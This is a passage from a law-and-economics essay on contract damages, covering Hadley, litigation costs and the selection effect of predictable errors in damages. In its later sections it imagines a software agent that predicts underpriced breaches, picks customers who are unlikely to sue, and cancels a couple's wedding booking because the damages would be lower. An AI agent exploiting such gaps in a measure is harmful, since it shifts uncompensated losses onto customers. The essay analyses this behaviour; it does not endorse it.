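*Hadley*'s advantage is not clear-cut, because low-stakes customers can also disclose their stakes. Under full liability, they could offer to accept a $100 limit in return for the lower price. The carrier would then infer that anyone who stayed silent had high stakes, and the result would be the same as under *Hadley*. Ayres and Gertner preferred *Hadley*, as did Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell in 1991, but in both models that preference depends on high-stakes customers being the minority, so that fewer people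 have to disclose their stakes. Posner sees no reason to assume that they are. The assumption fits a trade in which a few customers have very high stakes and the rest have modest ones.

Bebchuk and Shavell also showed that *Hadley* can produce too much disclosure. If other high-stakes customers disclose their stakes, one who stays silent gets the low level of care meant for low-stakes customers. To avoid that, she may negotiate a special contract even if doing so costs more than the improvement over the moderate care that the carrier would give if nobody disclosed. Disclosure also works poorly if the carrier has market power. Jason Johnston pointed out that such a carrier may respond to disclosure by raising the customer's price well above the cost of the extra risk. She may then prefer to stay silent and go undercompensated.

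Gordley makes a different objection, that section 351 requires only that the promisee inform the promisor of the possible loss. The promisor need not agree to bear it or be paid for doing so. A carrier that charges every customer by weight and distance, for example, has not charged the miller for the risk that his mill will stand idle. The objection is strong when the promisee tells a clerk who cannot change the tariff, but weaker when a promisor who learns of the possible loss can quote a new price, refuse the job or insist on a limit to his liability.

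### Keeping the promisee careful

Undercompensation may also make promisees more prudent before a breach, an issue Robert Cooter examined in 1985. A firm that has arranged to rent warehouse space might lose $100 if the landlord breaches, but could cut that loss to $50 by spending $10 in advance to reserve space elsewhere. Full compensation gives the firm no reason to spend the $10. It also gives a business no reason to avoid building its whole production schedule around one delivery, which economists call over-reliance.

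Awarding nothing would make the firm careful but would leave the landlord with no reason to guard against a breach. Cooter proposed that damages not rise with the promisee's own carelessness. In the warehouse example, damages would stay at $50 whether or not the firm reserved other space. The firm would then spend $10 to avoid an uncompensated loss of $50, and the landlord would pay the full $50 that a breach costs a sensible tenant. Posner notes that no general rule of contract law does this. *Hadley* and mitigation make promisees somewhat more careful, but they do not require courts to determine what precautions a promisee should have taken before the breach.

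Cooter's argument supports awarding the baker less than $31,000, but not as little as $3,200. If she could not sensibly have kept a spare gear, her loss after every reasonable precaution is still $28,200. Damages below that sum would discourage her from relying on the supplier even when she should.

Most of the disclosure argument concerns accidental breaches that care can prevent, not deliberate ones. Posner himself points out that a seller who knows the buyer's loss but expects to pay only average damages will breach even when the buyer loses more than the seller gains. Craswell's *Instrumental Theories of Compensation* explains that economists have found no single best measure of damages because the amount that makes a promisee careful may be too low to make the promisor keep his word.

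If the baker had told the supplier about the airline order, the supplier would have owed $23,200 for breaching and would have turned down the $8,000. Under *Hadley*, then, wasteful breaches go undeterred only when the promisee stays silent or a court finds her loss disproportionate. But promisees may stay silent for many reasons: they may not know the rule, they may fear a higher price, or they may not learn of the potential loss until after they make the contract.

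### Contracts that exclude consequential loss

*Hadley* is a default rule, and businesses often change it by contract. A promisor may agree to cover more losses than the rule requires, or fewer. Posner observes that carriers often limit their liability and sell separate insurance for expensive goods.

A supplier's standard terms might exclude all consequential loss. Most of the baker's claim would then fail even if she had told the supplier everything, because her profits on bread, pastries and airline meals come from her dealings with other people. Such a clause would not ordinarily defeat a claim like the one in *Tractebel*, where the profit came from the price the buyer itself had promised to pay.

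Both sides may be better off with an exclusion. As Gordley argues, a customer with unusually high stakes might have to pay so much for full protection that she would rather bear the risk. If she can insure more cheaply than the supplier can, she should. But insurance would only compensate her, without giving the supplier any reason to perform. And once the exclusion is in place, telling him about her stakes doesn't change the damages he would owe for breach and only shows him how large a loss he won't have to pay for.

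### When the promisor knows the stakes anyway

The disclosure argument assumes that the promisee knows what she would lose from a breach and the promisor doesn't. But a supplier's software agent might infer the baker's potential losses from order histories, her website or the urgency of her messages. The effect on the damages the supplier would owe depends on when the agent learned of those potential losses and what a court would find it had reason to know.

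Suppose the agent had already found the airline order on the baker's website when it sold her the gear. Under section 351, a loss from special circumstances is foreseeable if the promisor had reason to know of them, even if the promisee did not tell him. The $20,000 would therefore be foreseeable and count toward her damages, but she would have to prove what the agent had seen, perhaps with a log of its searches. A court could still refuse to award it if it followed Alderson's language about circumstances "communicated" by the promisee, or the older requirement that the promisor have tacitly accepted the risk.

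The economic case for denying her damages is weak here, because withholding them cannot prompt her to reveal information the supplier already has, and his agent could have included the risk in its quote. Gordley would still ask whether the agent did. But if an agent sets each customer's price separately, it is harder to argue that it had no chance to charge for the risk.

Knowing how common large losses are counts for less than knowing which customer faces one. If an agent knows that one baker in twenty has a large order at stake, but not which one, a court would probably still treat the large loss as unusual. In Posner's account, that is what courts mean by unforeseeable.

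If the agent learns of the airline order only a week after selling the gear, damages stay at $3,200, because foreseeability depends on what the promisor had reason to know when he made the contract. That date is a sensible one because, as Alderson thought, it is unjust to deprive the parties of the chance to agree special terms, and a supplier who learns of a risk later has had no such chance. But the supplier decides whether to breach after learning of the risk. When the $8,000 offer arrives, the agent may know that the baker stands to lose more than $28,000 and that a court would disregard most of that loss.

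## How much of the loss is recovered once the cost of suing is counted?

The late gear cost the baker $31,000, but under the rules on damages she can claim only $3,200. If the supplier refuses to pay, she needs a court judgment to collect it, and a lawyer may charge more than $3,200 to get one.

### Who pays the lawyers

In the United States, expectation damages do not normally cover the promisee's legal fees. Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyer, win or lose, unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *Baker Botts LLP v ASARCO LLC* (2015), where a company had unsuccessfully challenged law firms' bills for work on its bankruptcy. The bankruptcy court also awarded the firms fees for the time they had spent defending the bills, but the Supreme Court held that the bankruptcy statute did not allow this.

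Heller (2018) argues in *An Overview of the Law of Attorney Fees in the United States* that the American rule has exceptions based on contract and on fairness, which make it less simple than it sounds. But federal judges cannot freely add exceptions. In a 1975 case about the trans-Alaska oil pipeline, the U.S. Supreme Court refused fees to opponents of the project who claimed to have acted as a "private attorney general", and held that only Congress could authorize such an exception.

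Under the English rule, the loser pays much of the winner's costs. This is the general rule in the civil procedure rules that the Ministry of Justice publishes for England and Wales, though a judge may order otherwise. Winners usually still bear part of their own costs. Bristows' *Outline of the rules concerning costs orders in litigation*, a law firm's guide, says the loser may not have to pay the winner's actual costs in full.

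### When a claim is worth bringing

Let A be the award, q the promisee's chance of winning it and k her own legal costs. Under the American rule, she gains by suing only if

qA > k

Suppose the couple in the wedding example have a 90% chance of winning their $500. The claim's expected value is $450. If a lawyer would charge $2,000, they would lose $1,550 on average by suing, so they don't sue.

Unless the photographer pays voluntarily, D is then zero instead of $500. His agent will accept any offer above the $3,000 the couple had agreed to pay, and every offer between $3,000 and $5,000 leads to a breach that destroys value. Without the cost of suing, that range started at $3,500. If the agent takes the $4,200 booking, the photographer keeps the whole $1,200 gain and the couple bear the whole $2,000 loss.

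In practice, D falls towards zero but doesn't reach it, because some people sue out of anger or principle and the photographer can't be sure who they are. If one couple in ten would sue regardless, and defending the case would cost him $2,000, he expects to pay a tenth of $2,450, or $245. Courts could in principle offset the missing lawsuits by multiplying the awards in the cases promisees bring, but ordinary expectation damages don't include this adjustment.

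The English rule changes the calculation. Let c be the promisor's legal costs, and suppose the loser pays everything. The promisee then has no legal costs if she wins and pays both sides' costs if she loses, so suing is worthwhile if

qA > (1 − q)(k + c)

If each side would spend $2,000, the couple should sue for their $500 if their chance of winning is above about 89%. The English rule therefore helps people with small but strong claims and discourages people with doubtful ones. But a modest gap in cost recovery can remove the benefit. If winners recover only 70% of their costs, the couple would spend $2,000 to get back $1,900, even if they were certain to win. (In England, a claim this small would normally go through a simplified procedure in which the winner usually cannot recover lawyers' fees.)

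### What contract cases cost and what they bring in

*Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (Hannaford-Agor and Waters, 2013) estimates that the median cost of taking an American contract case through trial is about $91,000 per side. Lawyers often refuse to disclose what they charged in real cases, so the researchers, from the National Center for State Courts, asked them how many hours each stage of a "typical" case takes. They multiplied those hours by the hourly rates the lawyers reported and added expert witness fees. A contract case took roughly 370 hours, 39% of which were for the trial itself.

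The estimate is rough. It rests on full or partial answers from 312 of the roughly 6,500 members of an association of experienced trial lawyers, surveyed in the summer of 2012. Many of them found it hard to picture a typical case. Costs also varied widely. For car accidents, they ran from about $18,000 at the 25th percentile to $109,000 at the 75th. Hannaford-Agor (2016) reports in *Benefits and Costs of Civil Justice Reform* that costs roughly double between the 25th percentile and the median for every type of case. By that ratio, a relatively cheap contract trial would cost about $45,000.

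Most cases end before trial, which saves money. Hannaford-Agor applied a refined version of the model to Utah and estimates that each side in a contract case other than debt collection saves more than $58,000 by settling after the exchange of evidence instead of seeking a trial judgment. Each side can save up to $17,000 more by settling without formal negotiations, and up to another $12,000 by exchanging little or no evidence.

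Awards are usually far smaller than the cost of suing. The National Center for State Courts (2015) examined 925,344 civil cases that courts in ten urban counties closed between July 2012 and June 2013. Among contract judgments that awarded money, the median was $2,272, and three-quarters were below $5,000. Just starting a lawsuit cost each side between about $2,400 and $7,300, depending on the type of case.

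However, these judgments are a poor sample of the losses that breach causes. Debt collectors, landlords and mortgage lenders brought most of the contract cases, and their claims are easy to prove. Many of the defendants never responded. In Utah, taking a debt case through trial cost a median of only $2,698 per side. The data also exclude people who never sued, such as a couple who decided not to sue over a wedding.

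Trials give a better picture of the contracts people actually dispute. The median award to winning plaintiffs in contract trials in 2005 was $35,000, according to a summary by NCJRS, a US government reference service. Juries awarded a median of $75,000 and judges $25,000. These awards are low compared with a cost of $91,000, even allowing for the seven years between the surveys. Some plaintiffs probably expected to win more, and some trials must cost much less than the lawyers' typical case. A plaintiff may also go to trial because she has already spent most of the money and only the remaining cost matters to her decision.

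### Small claims and the gap above them

Small-claims courts use simpler procedures to make modest cases affordable. Suppose the couple could bring their claim there for $150 in fees and lost time. They would expect to recover $450, so suing would be worthwhile. Breach would again cost the photographer about $450, plus the value of his time. The couple would still be $1,700 short on average, because the court would ignore what his style was worth to them.

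The National Center for State Courts found that half of small-claims cases closed within 70 days. But lawyers represented 76% of the plaintiffs and only 13% of the defendants. The researchers conclude that courts designed for people without lawyers have become a favourite venue for debt collectors.

Small-claims courts also limit the size of claims. The limit was $10,000 in two of the ten counties and averaged $5,938 in the others. The baker's $3,200 claim is below it. But if she had told the supplier about her airline order, her claim would be $23,200, which is too large for small claims and too small to justify even a $45,000 trial. She could usually drop the excess and sue for the maximum. If the maximum were $6,000, the supplier would still profit from selling the gear to the customer who offered $8,000 more for it. Under *Hadley*, telling him about the order was supposed to prevent that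 sale by exposing him to a $23,200 award, but the award won't deter him if she can't afford to pursue it.

Texas has tried to make claims of this size cheaper to bring. Since 2013, its courts have put cases worth up to $100,000 on a faster track that allows six hours of witness interviews before trial and 180 days to exchange evidence. Hannaford-Agor reports that the share of cases ending in settlement rose from 49% to 66%, and the median settlement came five months earlier. The evaluation compared cases filed before and after the change, so other causes may have contributed. Anything that lowers k, including AI tools that help people prepare claims, makes more breaches worth suing over.

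### Arbitration, class actions and delay

Many contracts require the parties to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The National Center for State Courts mentions consumer products, employment and health care as areas where contracts keep disputes out of court. Arbitration can make a claim cheaper or more expensive to pursue. A customer may save money if the company pays the arbitrator and the hearing takes place by phone, but not if she has to pay half the arbitrator's fee. The company usually writes the clause, so it has some control over how much a breach will cost it.

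A class-action waiver, in which customers give up the right to sue as a group, matters most when each loss is small. Suppose a printing firm cancels 2,000 orders for photo albums and each customer loses $50. If suing alone costs $150, no customer will do it. But one lawyer could sue for all of them, spend $40,000 and recover $100,000. If every customer has signed a waiver, the firm can expect to pay almost nothing. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), an antitrust case, the US Supreme Court enforced such a waiver even though proving an individual claim would have cost more than the claimant could win.

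Delay also makes breach cheaper. Half the contract cases in the ten counties closed within 107 days, and most debt collections were among these quick ones, but a quarter of cases took more than 371 days. If the supplier can earn 6% a year on his money, paying the baker $3,200 two years late is equivalent to paying about $2,850 on time.

An award of interest can remove this advantage. Under section 354 of the Restatement, the promisee is entitled to interest if the promisor failed to pay a definite sum or to provide something with a fixed or ascertainable value. In other cases, the court may award interest if justice requires it, so the baker cannot count on interest on her lost profits. Even if she gets 6%, she ends up about $420 short if she has to borrow $3,200 at 12% for those two years.

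### When legal costs deter the promisor

The promisor has to pay a lawyer too. Under the American rule, if the promisee sues and neither side settles, he expects to pay

D = qA + c

The promisor's own legal costs can raise this sum above the promisee's loss. Suppose the promisee has an 80% chance of winning and each side would spend $91,000 on the lawsuit.

| Award if she wins | Average award | Her gain from suing | Price of breach |
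|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | −$51,000 | About $0 |
| $110,000 | $88,000 | −$3,000 | About $0 |
| $120,000 | $96,000 | $5,000 | $187,000 |
| $150,000 | $120,000 | $29,000 | $211,000 |

Suppose the $150,000 award equals the promisee's real loss. A promisor who expects a trial will turn down a gain of $180,000 from breach, even though it is larger than her loss. If he does breach, she ends up $121,000 short on average. Breach costs him too much and still leaves her undercompensated because $182,000 goes to lawyers and experts. Counting that money, the breach costs the two of them $332,000 together, so he is right to turn down $180,000 unless they can settle cheaply.

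They have a strong incentive to settle. Before either side spends anything on lawyers, she is better off accepting any sum above $29,000 than going to trial, and he is better off paying any sum below $211,000. The midpoint of that range is $120,000, which is also the average award.

The table also makes the threshold look sharper than it is, because it treats legal costs as a single payment at the start, when they actually build up in stages. A promisee with a $50,000 claim wouldn't commit $91,000 to it at the outset. But if she reached the eve of trial, the remaining costs might be only about $35,000, less than the $40,000 she could expect to win, so she would go ahead. A promisor who foresaw this might settle early, so a claim somewhat below the threshold can still cost him something. A $500 claim that needs a $2,000 lawyer is much safer for him to ignore.

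### The option not to sue

A promisee may also stay out of court because the breach left her better off. Avraham and Liu (2009) show in *Private Information and the Option to Not Sue* that this affects how often promisors breach, even if suing is free and courts measure losses perfectly.

In the model, a buyer and seller agree on a price before either knows exactly what the deal will be worth. Later, the seller privately learns his costs and the buyer privately learns how much she values the goods. The seller then decides whether to deliver, and if he doesn't, the buyer decides whether to sue.

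Suppose the price of a machine is $90, payable on delivery. The seller knows only that the machine is equally likely to be worth $40 or $160 to the buyer, an average of $100. The best rule he could follow is to build it if it costs him less than $100.

If the court always awards $10, the difference between the average value and the price, the buyer always sues. The seller is willing to lose up to $10 on the machine to avoid paying that award, so he builds it whenever it costs less than $100, as he should.

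Now suppose the court awards her actual loss. If the machine is worth $160 to her, she sues and receives $70. If it is worth $40, she is better off not buying it for $90, so she doesn't sue, and the court would not make her give the seller the $50 she saved. The seller therefore pays $35 on average and builds the machine unless it costs more than $125. More accurate damages thus lead to too few breaches, because at a cost of $110 he still builds a machine worth only $100 on average.

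Avraham and Liu conclude that the fixed award is the best money remedy in their model. An order to perform may do better or worse than the award, depending on how costs and values are distributed. Allowing such orders doesn't force every seller to deliver either, because a buyer who no longer wants the goods won't ask for one.

The cost of suing can reverse the error, so that the seller breaches too often. If suing costs the buyer $80, she won't sue even to recover $70. The seller then pays nothing for breaching and does so whenever the machine costs more than $90, including when it costs $95 and is worth $100 on average. Avraham and Liu report that a companion paper still finds fixed damages better in most cases when litigation is costly, partly because the buyer doesn't have to prove her actual loss. But in this example, a $10 award wouldn't deter the seller if it cost the buyer $80 to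 claim.

### Losses that a business would rather hide

Besides paying lawyers, a firm that sues for lost profits may have to disclose its margins, customers or plans, and American procedure gives the other side broad rights to demand documents before trial. *The Secrecy Interest in Contract Law* (Ben-Shahar and Bernstein, 2000) argues that the economic case for expectation damages implicitly assumes that promisees can reveal their losses without any disadvantage to themselves.

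To prove that her bread earns $600 a day, the baker would have to open her accounts to the supplier. A court can keep them from the public, but the supplier's side must see enough of them to challenge her figures. The supplier might then realize that she could afford to pay more. If he raised his prices by 10% on the $10,000 of parts and repairs she buys from him each year, she would lose $1,000 a year, which would add up to more than her whole $3,200 claim within four years.

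If s is what disclosure would cost her, the condition for suing under the American rule becomes

qA > k + s

A flat award would avoid this problem because she could collect it without revealing her profits. As Avraham and Liu note, Ben-Shahar and Bernstein suggest that flat damages may therefore be more efficient than full compensation, even though they match each promisee's loss less closely.

How much a buyer must disclose to sue depends on the kind of loss she claims. To recover the extra price of a substitute, she need only show what she paid. She has to reveal much more to recover lost profits, because the rule requiring reasonable certainty pushes her to produce the records she would most like to keep private.

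## What happens when a party can predict which breaches are underpriced?

The gap between damages and real loss varies greatly between contracts. A factory that buys a standard part elsewhere may recover almost everything it loses. The baker with the late gear recovers about a tenth of her loss, and a couple who cannot afford to sue recover nothing. A breach can also cost the promisor more than the promisee lost, because of legal costs or a generous jury. A breach is underpriced if the price of breach, D, is below the real loss, L, and overpriced if D is above L.

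If overpriced breaches offset underpriced ones, damages would be right on average. Whether that is enough depends on what the promisor knows when deciding whether to perform.

### Errors the promisor cannot foresee

Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, considered when it is worth measuring harm precisely. They concluded that accuracy has no effect on people who don't know, when they act, how much harm they might cause. Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, illustrates this with careless driving. A driver knows that carelessness may injure someone, but not whom, or what the victim earns. A court could award the average loss to everyone who loses a limb, or it could pay medical and occupational experts to work out each victim's own loss. The driver expects to pay the same amount either way, so he drives the same way, and as far as his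 driving is concerned the experts' fees are wasted. (Precise awards may still be worth having for victims without insurance.)

The same reasoning applies to a carrier that makes thousands of deliveries. If it expects to owe $100 on average for a late delivery, it takes the same care whether courts award $100 every time or vary unpredictably between $60 and $140.

Kaplow separately considers cases in which a person can foresee the harm they would cause. He gives breach of contract as an example, because a party thinking of breaching may know a good deal about what the other side would lose. If damages are set at the average loss, that party will be too willing to breach when the other side's loss is unusually high and too willing to perform when it is unusually low.

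However, a promisor who cares only about his own balance wants to predict D and doesn't need to know L. *Predictable and Unpredictable Error in Tort Awards* (Rasmusen 1995) separates the errors that a party can predict from those he can't. A plaintiff who knows that he caused his own accident, but that a credible witness believes otherwise, can predict that the court will err in his favour. He may also know that the judge's attention will wander during the trial, but not when, so he can't predict which side that will help. Rasmusen studies plaintiffs, who choose which claims to bring. A promisor chooses whether to breach before any claim exists.

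### Errors he can foresee

In a simple model, a promisor has many contracts, and breaking any of them would cost the promisee 100. The promisor's gain from breach, g, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 200. Nobody has legal costs. Courts would award 60 in half of the contracts and 140 in the other half, regardless of g, so average damages equal the promisee's loss.

Suppose first that he cannot tell the halves apart. He expects to pay 100, so he breaches whenever g exceeds 100, which is half the time. His gain in those cases averages 150, and he keeps 50 of it after damages, or 25 per contract averaged over all contracts. Promisees receive 100 on average for a loss of 100. The total surplus from breach, compared with performing every contract, is therefore 25 per contract. Perfectly accurate damages would produce the same total.

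Now suppose the promisor can tell whether damages will be 60 or 140. When they are 60, he breaches if his gain g exceeds 60, which happens 70% of the time. His gain in those cases averages 130, so he keeps 70 per breach after paying damages, or 49 averaged over all such contracts. Each breach leaves the promisee 40 short, an average loss of 28 per contract. When damages are 140, he breaches only 30% of the time. His gain then averages 170, so he keeps 30 per breach, or 9 per contract, and each breach leaves the promisee 40 better off, or 12 per contract.

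| | Damages of 60 | Damages of 140 | All contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share breached | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Promisor | +49 | +9 | +29 |
| Promisees | −28 | +12 | −8 |
| Total | +21 | +21 | +21 |

A promisor who can predict damages earns an extra 4 per contract, but promisees lose 8, so the total falls from 25 to 21. He still breaches half of his contracts, but seven in ten of his breaches are now underpriced. He pays average damages of 84 per breach (70% of 60 plus 30% of 140), although each breach causes a loss of 100. The selection effect is this concentration of breaches where damages are low relative to the loss. Across all contracts, the damages courts would award would equal the loss on average, but a researcher who looked only at the broken contracts would find damages 16% too low.

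The missing 4 comes from two kinds of mistake. In the low-damages half, the promisor breaches when his gain is between 60 and 100, which destroys value, and in the high-damages half he performs when his gain is between 100 and 140, even though breach would have created value. Each range covers a fifth of the contracts in its half, and each mistake wastes 20 on average.

The waste rises with the square of the error. If damages were 80 and 120, the total would fall by 1, but if they were 20 and 180, it would fall by 16. A few large, recognizable errors can therefore cause more waste than many small ones.

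The promisor's forecasts don't have to be perfect either. Suppose he guesses whether a contract is in the low or high half and is right three times out of four. He expects to pay 80 when he guesses "low" and 120 when he guesses "high", and he breaches when he would gain more than that from breaching. He earns 26 and promisees lose 2, so their combined gain is 24. The waste is a quarter of what perfect forecasts cause, because only the part of the error that he can predict affects his choice.

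### When forecasting helps

The same forecasts can also create value. Suppose the real loss is instead 60 in the contracts where damages are 60, and 140 where they are 140. A promisor who can tell the two kinds of contract apart behaves as before and still earns 29. Every promisee is now fully compensated, so the total gain is also 29, compared with 25 if the promisor couldn't tell the contracts apart. This is why accurate damages are worth paying for in Kaplow's second case.

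Forecasting therefore adds 4 if the differences in damages reflect real differences in loss and subtracts 4 if they are all error. The promisor earns the same in both versions, so he cannot tell from his profits which one he is in. In the model's intermediate cases, forecasting raises the total if contracts with $1 higher damages have real losses that are, on average, more than 50 cents higher. It lowers the total if the average difference is smaller.

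Results on this test would vary by trade. If the price of coal rises, a disappointed buyer's damages and her real loss rise together. The baker's airline order, however, added $20,000 to her loss but nothing to her damages, because she had not told the supplier about it. The couple's fondness for their photographer's style also added nothing to their damages.

### The cost of a forecast

Forecasting what a court would award takes work. In Kaplow's third case, people can foresee the harm only by paying to learn about it. Those with very high or very low benefits don't do so, because what they learn is unlikely to change what they do.

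The promisor in the original model, where every loss is 100, is in a similar position. The forecast doesn't change his decision when his gain from breach, g, is 150 (he breaches) or 50 (he performs). It is most useful to him when g is 100. Half the time he learns that damages are 60, breaches and keeps 40, so the forecast is worth 20 to him on average. If a lawyer charged 25 for a forecast, he would never buy one, and damages would work as well as if they were accurate.

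If a forecast cost 10, the promisor would buy one whenever his gain was between 80 and 120, which is a fifth of the time. If a software agent cut the cost to 1, he would buy one whenever his gain was between 62 and 138. Total surplus, net of forecast spending, is 25 if he buys no forecasts, 22 if they cost 10 and about 21 if they cost 1. Cheaper forecasts help the promisor but reduce the two parties' combined surplus.

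A forecast is also worth less when the contract is small. If damages on an order for party decorations might be $40 too high or too low, no forecast could be worth more than $20 to the seller, and nobody would hire a lawyer for that. A shipbuilder whose damages were uncertain by $4 million would already pay for a legal opinion. Cheap forecasts might therefore mainly bring this kind of calculation to consumer contracts.

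### Adding a general bias

If the omissions outweigh the occasional windfalls, as the previous sections suggest, damages are too low on average. Suppose every award in the model is 20 lower, so that courts award 40 or 120, and 80 on average.

| | Promisor | Promisees | Total | Average damages per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, can't predict | 25 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| No bias, can predict | 29 | −8 | 21 | 84 |
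| Bias of 20, can't predict | 36 | −12 | 24 | 80 |
| Bias of 20, can predict | 40 | −20 | 20 | 67 |

The bias lowers the total by 1 whether or not the promisor can predict damages, and his ability to predict them lowers it by 4 whether or not there is a bias. (The two effects add up this neatly only because every gain between 0 and 200 is equally likely.)

A court that knew the size of the bias could remove it by adding 20 to every award. The selection effect would remain, and raising every award further would not help. Suppose courts noticed that awards of 60 and 140 averaged 84 in the contracts that promisors break, and raised both by 16. The average payment would rise to about 97 per breach, which is nearly full compensation, but the total value created would fall from 21 to 20.4. The increase would prevent the same number of breaches in each half, but those prevented in the high-damages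 half would have created 48 each on average, while those prevented in the low-damages half would have destroyed only 32.

### Choosing whom to promise

So far the promisor has accepted every contract offered to him. If he can predict damages before he signs, he can also favour customers to whom he would owe little if he breached.

With awards of 60 and 140, he would sign only the customers with damages of 60. He would earn 49 per contract from the option to breach, and the promisees would lose 28. The combined gain would still be 21, because an award that is 40 too low reduces it by as much as one that is 40 too high, but all of the waste would come from value-destroying breaches. If the bias is added, he would sign only the customers with damages of 40. He would break 80% of his promises and earn 64 per contract, and the promisees would lose 48, for a combined gain of 16. That is 9 less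 than in the first version of the model. The bias accounts for 1 of the 9, predicting damages on existing contracts for 4, and choosing the customers for 4. These figures leave out the ordinary profit on the contracts he turns down.

Customers who understood this would pay less for his promises. If they paid 48 less, he would keep only 16 per contract, compared with 25 if damages were accurate. He would then have a reason to promise more than the law requires. But customers would have to know roughly as much as he does about what a court would leave out of damages, and a couple booking a photographer probably don't.

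### Takers who pick undervalued assets

Scholars of property law have debated a similar problem since 1972, when Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways of protecting an entitlement. A property rule forbids anyone to take the entitlement without the owner's consent, while a liability rule lets anyone take it by paying a sum that officials set. Markovits and Schwartz note that expectation damages are a liability rule.

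In *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, Kaplow and Shavell (1996) tried to explain why the law often uses liability rules for pollution and accidents but generally uses property rules for possessions. Their case for liability rules relies on averages. A court may not know how much smoke harms a particular neighbour, but if it charges the factory for the average harm in similar cases, the factory can compare that charge with its own benefit, which the court doesn't know either.

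They thought this worked less well if the same qualities make a thing valuable to both its owner and a potential taker. Suppose each painting in a town is equally likely to be worth 60 or 140 to its owner. A court can't tell which are which, so it awards 100 for any of them. A collector values each painting at 10 less than its owner does, so the good ones are worth 130 to him and the others 50. He takes only the good ones and pays 100 for each. Each time, he gains 30 and the owner loses 40, a net loss of 10. The court's figure is correct on average for the town's paintings but too low for every painting he takes.

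In reply, Ayres and Goldbart (2003), in *Correlated Values in the Theory of Property and Liability Rules*, argued that courts can raise the damages that takers expect to pay. If the court charged 140, this collector would take nothing, while someone who valued a good painting at 160 could still take it and leave the owner no worse off. They acknowledge "real problems of implementation", since the court must work out which assets will attract takers and what those assets are worth.

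Smith (2004), in *Property and Property Rules*, thinks those problems are decisive. He borrows an example from the economist Yoram Barzel about a grocer who sells every orange in a bin at one price. The price may be right for the average orange, but customers squeeze and compare the fruit to find the best ones. Their effort changes who gets the best oranges without producing any better ones. Similarly, Smith argues, a liability rule encourages people to spend money looking for assets that a court would undervalue. The promisor who pays 10 for a forecast of damages is spending money in this way.

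Smith worries less about random error than about the bias that arises when both parties know more about the asset than the court does. An owner may have bought land because she expects a rock formation on it to attract tourists in twenty years. A taker who comes to share that view can take the land and pay what ordinary land is worth, unless the owner can persuade a judge that her prediction is sound. Judges have good reason to be sceptical, because every owner would like to claim hidden value, and owners would exploit judges who believed such claims too easily. Owners who expect to be underpaid also have less reason to look for new uses of their land.

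Smith also compares people who take property to Rasmusen's plaintiffs, because a taker chooses both whether to take and from whom. A promisor has less choice, since he can only break promises he has made. But he usually knows his customers better than a taker knows a stranger, and his gain from breach often comes from a second buyer who wants the thing for the same reasons as the first. Suppose a used-car dealer has sold a car with an unusually good engine, and another customer drives it and offers $1,000 more. The first buyer also chose the car for its engine, but a court that looks up the price of an average car of that model and mileage will award her nothing for the engine's quality.

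### What a wilful breach reveals

Judge Cardozo would have denied the "willful transgressor" the gentler measure of damages that he allowed the builder who installed the wrong pipes. Economists have usually seen no reason to treat deliberate breaches differently, since the promisee's loss is the same either way. In 2009 the legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar argued for treating them differently because a wilful breach is evidence about the person who committed it. They reasoned that someone who breaks a promise because it is profitable is more likely than average to have cut corners elsewhere, in ways his customers never discovered. Extra damages for the breach that was discovered can make up for the undiscovered ones.

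The argument applies well to the photographer's agent. If it cancels a wedding booking after comparing g with D, it might make the same comparison when deciding how long to spend editing the pictures, and the couple couldn't check. The inference is weaker for a promisor who announces his breach at once and pays the damages in full without being sued, because people who hide things don't usually do that.

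A deliberate breach can be evidence that the promisee lost more than the court would award. In the first version of the model, someone who knows only that the promisor broke the contract and can predict damages should raise the probability that the breach was underpriced from 50% to 70%. But a court also knows the award it has calculated. Rasmusen shows that in his setting, a plaintiff who can predict the court's error reveals nothing more by suing, because he considers only the total he expects to receive, not how much of it is true harm and how much is error. By the same logic, a promisor who considers only the damages D reveals by breaching that his gain was larger than D, which tells the court nothing more about the promisee's loss L. The used-car dealer is an exception because the rival's offer is evidence that the first buyer lost something valuable.

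Rasmusen finds that courts should distrust their own extreme measurements, because an unusually high or low figure is more likely to contain a large error. They should therefore raise very low awards and reduce very high ones. In the original model, where every loss is 100, setting both awards to 100 would end the selection effect. Real losses vary, so a low award may be correct. And if a legal rule excludes the same kind of loss from every case, comparing a low award with other awards won't reveal the omission.

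### Which promisees would bear the cost

A promisor's agent would only have to estimate D, not look for vulnerable customers, because its estimates would tend to be low for some promisees.

One such group is people who value performance for personal reasons. Craswell describes a collector who would pay $250 for a widget with a market value of $50 because he needs it to complete his collection. If a court would award only the market value, the agent has no reason to prefer breaching the collector's contract over that of a buyer with no special attachment to the widget, since D is the same for both. But the agent would owe more to a business that could prove $250 in lost profits. Breaches would therefore shift towards losses that don't appear in accounts.

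People with small claims are the easiest to identify, because the agent needs to know little more than the size of the order. Avraham and Liu point out that the research on accurate damages largely assumes that victims always sue. If the cost of suing deterred every promisee in the low-damages half of the original model, D would be zero for that half and the promisor would break all those contracts. The total surplus in that half would fall from 21 to zero.

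Weak evidence has a similar effect. As Chiang notes, courts often see plaintiffs who can clearly prove that they suffered a loss but not how large it was. An agent might identify customers likely to have this problem in advance, because their business opened recently or the agreement was made by telephone, and it could weaken their evidence further by not putting its own promises in writing.

A firm that insists on strict confidentiality terms when it signs a contract may reveal to the supplier that it would dislike handing over its accounts in a lawsuit. Even if the firm's loss is large and its records are excellent, D may be low because the firm would rather not use those records.

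A promisor who must breach one of two contracts can also select in this way. Suppose the photographer has mistakenly booked the couple's wedding and a company's party for the same Saturday, for the same fee. If he cancelled the wedding, the couple would lose $2,000, of which a court would award $500. If he cancelled the party, the company would have to pay $700 more for a substitute that suited it just as well, and a court would award the full $700. Leaving legal costs aside, the agent cancels the wedding, unless the couple find out in time and pay to keep their date. Cancelling the wedding instead of the party saves the photographer $200 and increases the total loss by $1,300.

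## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

The photographer's agent cancels the wedding instead of the party because the photographer will owe less in damages, even though cancelling the wedding does more harm. This sounds like Goodhart's law, because courts use damages to measure harm and the agent has exploited an error in the measurement.

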